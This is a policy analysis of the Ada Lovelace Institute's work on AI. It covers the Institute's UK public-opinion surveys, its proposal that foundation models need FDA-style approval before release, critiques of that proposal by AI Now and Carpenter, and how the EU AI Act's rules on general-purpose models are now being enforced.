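The Institute ran two large surveys of public opinion with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The results appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Both surveys used panels that polling companies had recruited at random, which is better than letting people volunteer. Most people answered online, and a few hundred across the two surveys answered by phone.

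| | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 4,010 adults in Great Britain | 3,513 adults in the UK |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Fieldwork | November and December 2022 | October and November 2024 |
| More comfortable with laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| More comfortable with a way to appeal AI decisions | 59% | 65% |

In the first survey, the researchers asked people which of seven things, if any, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used", and let them choose as many as they liked. The most popular option was laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies and guide the use of all AI technologies", followed by "clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision". The question in the second survey was very similar.

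The Institute announced the first result under the headline *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023), but being more comfortable with something isn't quite the same as supporting it. Someone might find a law reassuring and still think it would cost too much. The survey didn't give a cost for any of the options, so respondents had little reason not to tick them.

Other polls suggest the headline was right anyway. In a King's College London survey, two-thirds of people wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% of people in a later poll by the Institute supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

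The apparent rise from 62% to 72% is less certain. The researchers interviewed different people each time, included Northern Ireland only in the second survey, and call the comparison indicative. Much also changed between the surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the first fieldwork began, and 40% of people had used a chatbot of this kind by late 2024.

National averages can also hide the views of the people the Institute is most concerned about. In the 2025 survey, 39% of the public were concerned about the police using facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The first survey had only 90 Black respondents, too few for a reliable comparison. For the second, the researchers invited every Black member of the panel and got 198 replies.

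A survey is also a poor way to find out what people would think if they knew more. Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, so most were giving their first reaction to a short description.

The Institute has tried to deal with this through deliberation, in which a small group learns about a subject before reaching a view. Its Citizens' Biometrics Council brought together 50 members of the public in 2020 to consider technologies such as facial recognition. They heard from and questioned experts and discussed the issues in a series of workshops. Their recommendations, published in 2021, included stronger legislation, an independent body to oversee the technology, and minimum standards for its design and use.

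This is much more useful to someone drafting a law than the percentage of people who would feel comfortable. But 50 people can't represent the country statistically, and the organisers' choice of experts may influence what they conclude. The Institute has also acknowledged doubts about whether governments are willing to act on such exercises.

Neither method settles the argument about the summit. People who want laws on AI may be thinking of benefit claims, cyber attacks or both, and the question about comfort did not cover which should come first.

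### Were extreme risks speculative?

In September 2023, Davies and Birtwistle warned that a narrow definition of safety would focus attention "only on challenges that remain speculative", meaning extreme risks, including threats to humanity's survival. "Speculative" was a fair description of human extinction, since nobody could prove or disprove that AI might cause it, but it was a less fair description of misuse.

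About seven weeks after the post, Bengio said at Chatham House that existing AI systems made it very easy to design toxic chemicals, and cited a recent paper on the subject. He also thought AI might match the best programmers at any time in the next few years, which would make it much more useful for cyber attacks. His chemical example was evidence about existing systems, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe was close, because a poison must still be made and released after it is designed.

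Models have become far more capable since then, as rising scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show. Taylor describes the US and China as developing ever more powerful agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The puzzle scores suggest that the Government was right to expect much more powerful models soon and to want to know what those models could do, although the scores don't measure whether a model can help with an attack.

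Fast progress also limits how far the Institute's argument about context applies. For risks such as weapons design, a model's abilities matter a great deal, and a regulator that looked only at how people use existing products could miss a dangerous new one.

None of this weakens the case for a broad definition much. The Institute's definition included misuse from the start, so it already covers an attack with a chemical that AI helped to design. The worker with the bad rota is also no better off now that frontier models are more capable.

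Agreeing on a broad definition of AI safety is easier than deciding how to divide a limited budget among the risks it covers. The Government has spent three years building a specialist body to test frontier models. If it had asked the same staff to cover hiring software and benefit systems as well, they would have had less time for those models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed giving other regulators the money and powers to do that work, which would have avoided the trade-off, but the Government provided only a small part of the money.

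## Should AI models need approval before release, as medicines do?

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted evidence that it is safe and works. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* proposed a similar rule for foundation models. Merlin Stein, a doctoral student at Oxford, and Connor Dunlop, the Institute's EU policy lead, wrote the paper. Bennett, then interim director, was not an author, but she has similarly wished for an AI equivalent of crash tests.

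The AI researcher Gary Marcus had already asked the US Senate for an FDA for AI that May, and Yoshua Bengio had made a similar call. Stein and Dunlop thought these proposals lacked detail, so they interviewed 20 people, including former FDA leaders and staff at AI companies. They did not try to show that the FDA was the best model to copy, and they admit that many of their interviewees may strongly favour it.

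The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), an October briefing for the Bletchley Park summit, had looked at a wider range of British regulators, covering medicines, food, finance, transport and energy. Regulators in these fields do more than prevent disasters. The Civil Aviation Authority, for example, also oversees value for money and the environmental effects of flying. The briefing doesn't treat any of these fields as a perfect match for AI, but it concludes that regulation helps innovation because people need to know that products are safe to use.

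### How the FDA approves a risky product

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, from low-risk Class I devices to Class III devices, which could cause severe harm and need the most evidence. Stein and Dunlop compare foundation models with Class III devices, a class that includes only about 2% of medical software.

They explain the process with an invented product, software that finds a vein in an image and guides a robotic arm to take blood. The developer first works out the product's risk class with the FDA's help, and keeps records of its data and code from then on. A new drug would next go through animal tests, but software like this can usually skip them.

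Before the developer tries the software on patients, the FDA has to approve the design of the trial, including the "endpoints", the results that will count as success. In the example, the developer tests the software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, and aims to show that it is 98% accurate and reduces waiting times.

FDA staff then review the results. They can inspect the company's records and premises, and can ask a committee of outside experts for advice. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company cannot sell the product. After approval, the FDA reviews safety data every six to twelve months, keeps a database of harmful incidents and can recall the product. The company can update the software within limits agreed in advance, but needs a new approval for a new use.

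Companies bear the burden of proof throughout the FDA's process. A former FDA chief counsel told Stein and Dunlop that this gives them an "interest in educating the FDA about the technology".

Congress created this system only after a scandal. American drug makers had promised to regulate themselves, but in 1937 a medicine containing an untested solvent killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress made companies submit drugs for review before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in other countries, it also required companies to provide evidence that their drugs work.

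### From training run to hospital

Stein and Dunlop find an equivalent in AI for most of what the FDA does:

| At the FDA | For a foundation model |
|---|---|
| Developers consult the FDA early on | Developers notify a regulator before a large training run |
| Developers keep quality records throughout | Developers document the training data and the model's abilities and risks |
| Trials expose a limited number of people to the product | Outside auditors test the model, and the developer may release it to a small group first |
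| The FDA approves the product before sale | A regulator approves the model before release |
| Companies report harmful incidents | Developers and deployers report incidents and near misses |
| The FDA can recall a product | Developers and deployers must restrict or withdraw a harmful model |
| Company fees cover about half the budget | Large developers help to pay for the regulator |

The table covers about half of the paper's 16 recommendations. Organisations that deploy AI in high-risk settings would also have to assess each use and get their sector regulator's approval for it. Companies that sell products built on a foundation model would tell people which model it was and whether they could deal with a human instead. AI regulators would be able to inspect premises and demand evidence. A few recommendations, including an AI ombudsman and clearer liability, repeat requests the Institute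 made to the British government in July.

Under Stein and Dunlop's proposal, a company would notify the regulator before training a new model and describe its training data. The cloud provider that rents out the chips would check who its customer is and cooperate with the regulator. The company would not need approval at this stage, so the regulator would have advance notice but no clear power to stop the training.

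When the model is ready, the company tests it and asks people to attack it to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Independent auditors run their own tests. The company may also give a few vetted researchers access, or try the model out under controlled conditions. It sends all the results to the regulator, which can consult outside experts and members of the public. If the regulator is not satisfied, it can block the release.

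Suppose the regulator approves a model, and a software firm uses it to build a hospital tool that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and allocates doctors' time. The model's approval does not cover this use, because healthcare is high-risk. The firm needs evidence about the tool itself, such as a study of how it performs with real patients, and the model's developer must share the information needed to assess the risks. In Britain, the medicines regulator could keep the tool off the market even though the model had been approved.

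Once a hospital is using the tool, staff report mistakes and near misses, and patients can complain to the ombudsman. If the fault lies in the model, its developer has to correct it, or withdraw the model if the harm is serious. The developer can do either if the model runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model for download, other people's copies will keep working. Stein and Dunlop leave open whether an FDA-style recall is possible for a foundation model.

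### A product with no stated use

The FDA approves a product for a particular use, so it can weigh the benefits against the risks for a particular group of patients. A foundation model has no single use, and no trial could cover everything people might do with it.

Stein and Dunlop accept that nobody can reliably identify a model's risks before its uses are clear. They would therefore have the regulator that approves models deal with risks that arise whatever the setting, and leave risks specific to a setting, such as a hospital, to sector regulators.

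The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, doubts that approval suits the models themselves. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that approval works best for finished applications, because a regulator can check whether they do their job. Foreseeing every harm from the underlying model might be impossible. The FDA also checks whether a product works, but the makers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. For models, AI Now would at least make documentation compulsory, and it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system.

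The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now both see a place for approval of applications, and both want developers to document their models. They differ on whether a regulator should be able to keep a model itself off the market. *Mission critical*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's own October briefing, gives some support to AI Now's position, since it says that many of AI's risks come from how a specific system works in practice and not from the abilities of the underlying model.

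Carpenter (2024) raises a more basic problem in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist, and Stein and Dunlop cite his history of the FDA. He argues that approval depends on a clearly defined product, known producers, and a list of possible harms, with some idea of how likely each is. Drug regulators, for example, know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly because regulators may struggle to define the product or identify who makes it, and nobody knows all the ways it could do harm. Carpenter still thinks governments could experiment with parts of the FDA's approach, which would be more practical if only a few companies made the models.

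Stein and Dunlop propose that the regulator at first ask mainly for transparency and exploratory evidence, then set firm thresholds once experts have agreed on good tests. This is a sensible way to learn, but it gives up much of what makes the FDA effective. A drug company knows before its trial what result it needs, whereas an AI developer would not know this for the first few years. During that time, the regulator would have to either approve almost everything or refuse models for reasons their developers could not have predicted. The paper also leaves open which models would need approval.

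Approval makes most sense for a short list of severe dangers. Testers can check before release whether a model helps people to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical weapons, and a mistake may be impossible to undo once people have downloaded the model. A rule limited to these dangers would be much narrower than the Institute's proposal, and would in effect make the testing that companies agreed to at the summit compulsory. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, for the reasons the Institute gave when it assessed those tests in 2024. But the regulator would know what to look for, whereas discrimination against job applicants is easier to judge when there is a hiring tool to examine.

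### Delay, cost and the influence of industry

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, oppose pre-release approval altogether, calling it "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay is a problem, because the last phase of a drug's trials before approval can take one to four years and a frontier model may be out of date in one or two. Stein and Dunlop suggest a faster route for AI that is clearly beneficial, but do not say how long a review should take.

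Stein and Dunlop are franker about cost. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, and they accept that this favours large companies and can lead to monopolies. AI Now shares this worry and points out that Microsoft had lobbied for a licensing scheme. Stein and Dunlop reply that regulators can help small firms. The European Medicines Agency gives small firms advice and charges them lower fees, and these firms' success rate rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020. The rise is encouraging, but the figures cover only firms that could afford to apply.

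Stein and Dunlop also point out that the FDA concentrates on direct risks to life and can miss unfairness. Some medical software, for example, misjudged what care Black patients needed because it relied on past spending. They hope impact assessments and public involvement would help an AI regulator notice such problems.

The FDA also depends on industry for expertise. In one scandal, the consultancy McKinsey advised it on opioids while drug companies were paying McKinsey to help sell them. Stein and Dunlop prefer the European Medicines Agency's rule, which bars its experts from having financial interests in the industry.

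They are less convincing about fees, which they see as funding that politicians cannot easily take away. AI Now warns that the companies that pay the FDA's fees have leverage over the agency because it has to submit its budgets to them. A levy fixed by law might avoid this problem if the companies had no say in how the regulator spent the money.

Requiring approval also faces a free speech objection, at least in the United States. The FDA's power over a drug begins when a company markets it, and a similar limit on marketing AI might conflict with the First Amendment. AI Now suggests that regulating sales may be better, although that could miss models that developers give away. Stein and Dunlop do not discuss the issue, which matters less for Britain and the EU.

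### What the Institute wanted from the EU

The EU was the most likely place for these ideas to become law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by autumn 2023 it was negotiating the final text with the European Parliament and the member states.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for duties on the developers of foundation models as well as on the organisations that deploy them. As in Britain, the Institute worried that smaller firms would be blamed for faults they could not fix. It also warned that the member states' draft appeared to let developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer.

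Developers would have to notify regulators of large training runs, pass an independent assessment before release, and release their models in stages. These rules would cover open models too, though the EU's new AI Office could exempt some that served the public. Deployers would have to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. Anyone affected could complain to a regulator, ask for an explanation of a decision or go to court.

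In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that they wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish information about their models, with some leeway on sanctions. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed their position to pressure from AI companies in their own countries.

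The Institute had already taken the opposite position in its October briefing, where it said that companies' self-assessments had consistently proved worse than independent audits. *Safe before sale* kept to that view in December. The three governments were right that much of the harm depends on how people use AI, as AI Now later argued too. But that is a poor reason to let developers regulate themselves, because sometimes only the developer can correct a fault.

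### What the EU can enforce now

The final AI Act included the binding duties on developers that the Institute wanted, but did not require approval before release. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the current rules for what EU law calls general-purpose AI models.

| What the Institute wanted | What the EU has |
|---|---|
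| Binding duties on developers | All developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content |
| Power to add duties for the most important models | Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Independent assessment before release | No such requirement for models |
| A strong central AI Office | The AI Office enforces the rules on models, with advice from 60 independent experts |
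| Easy ways to report problems | The AI Office takes complaints from the public, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models |

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

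This last power is the closest the EU comes to the FDA's veto. A drug company has to satisfy the FDA before it sells a drug, whereas an AI developer can release a model first, and the AI Office then has to find any problems.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, strengthened the AI Office. The Office now receives reports of serious incidents and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

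But the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, as the European Commission notes. The rules for areas such as employment and education will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

If a hospital in the EU bought the symptom tool today, the developer of the underlying model would already have to document the model, and the AI Office could act against that developer. If the tool counted as a medical device, it would have to comply with existing medical device law, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to it for well over a year. The EU has begun to enforce its rules on models before its rules on high-risk applications, although AI Now thinks FDA-style approval works best for applications.
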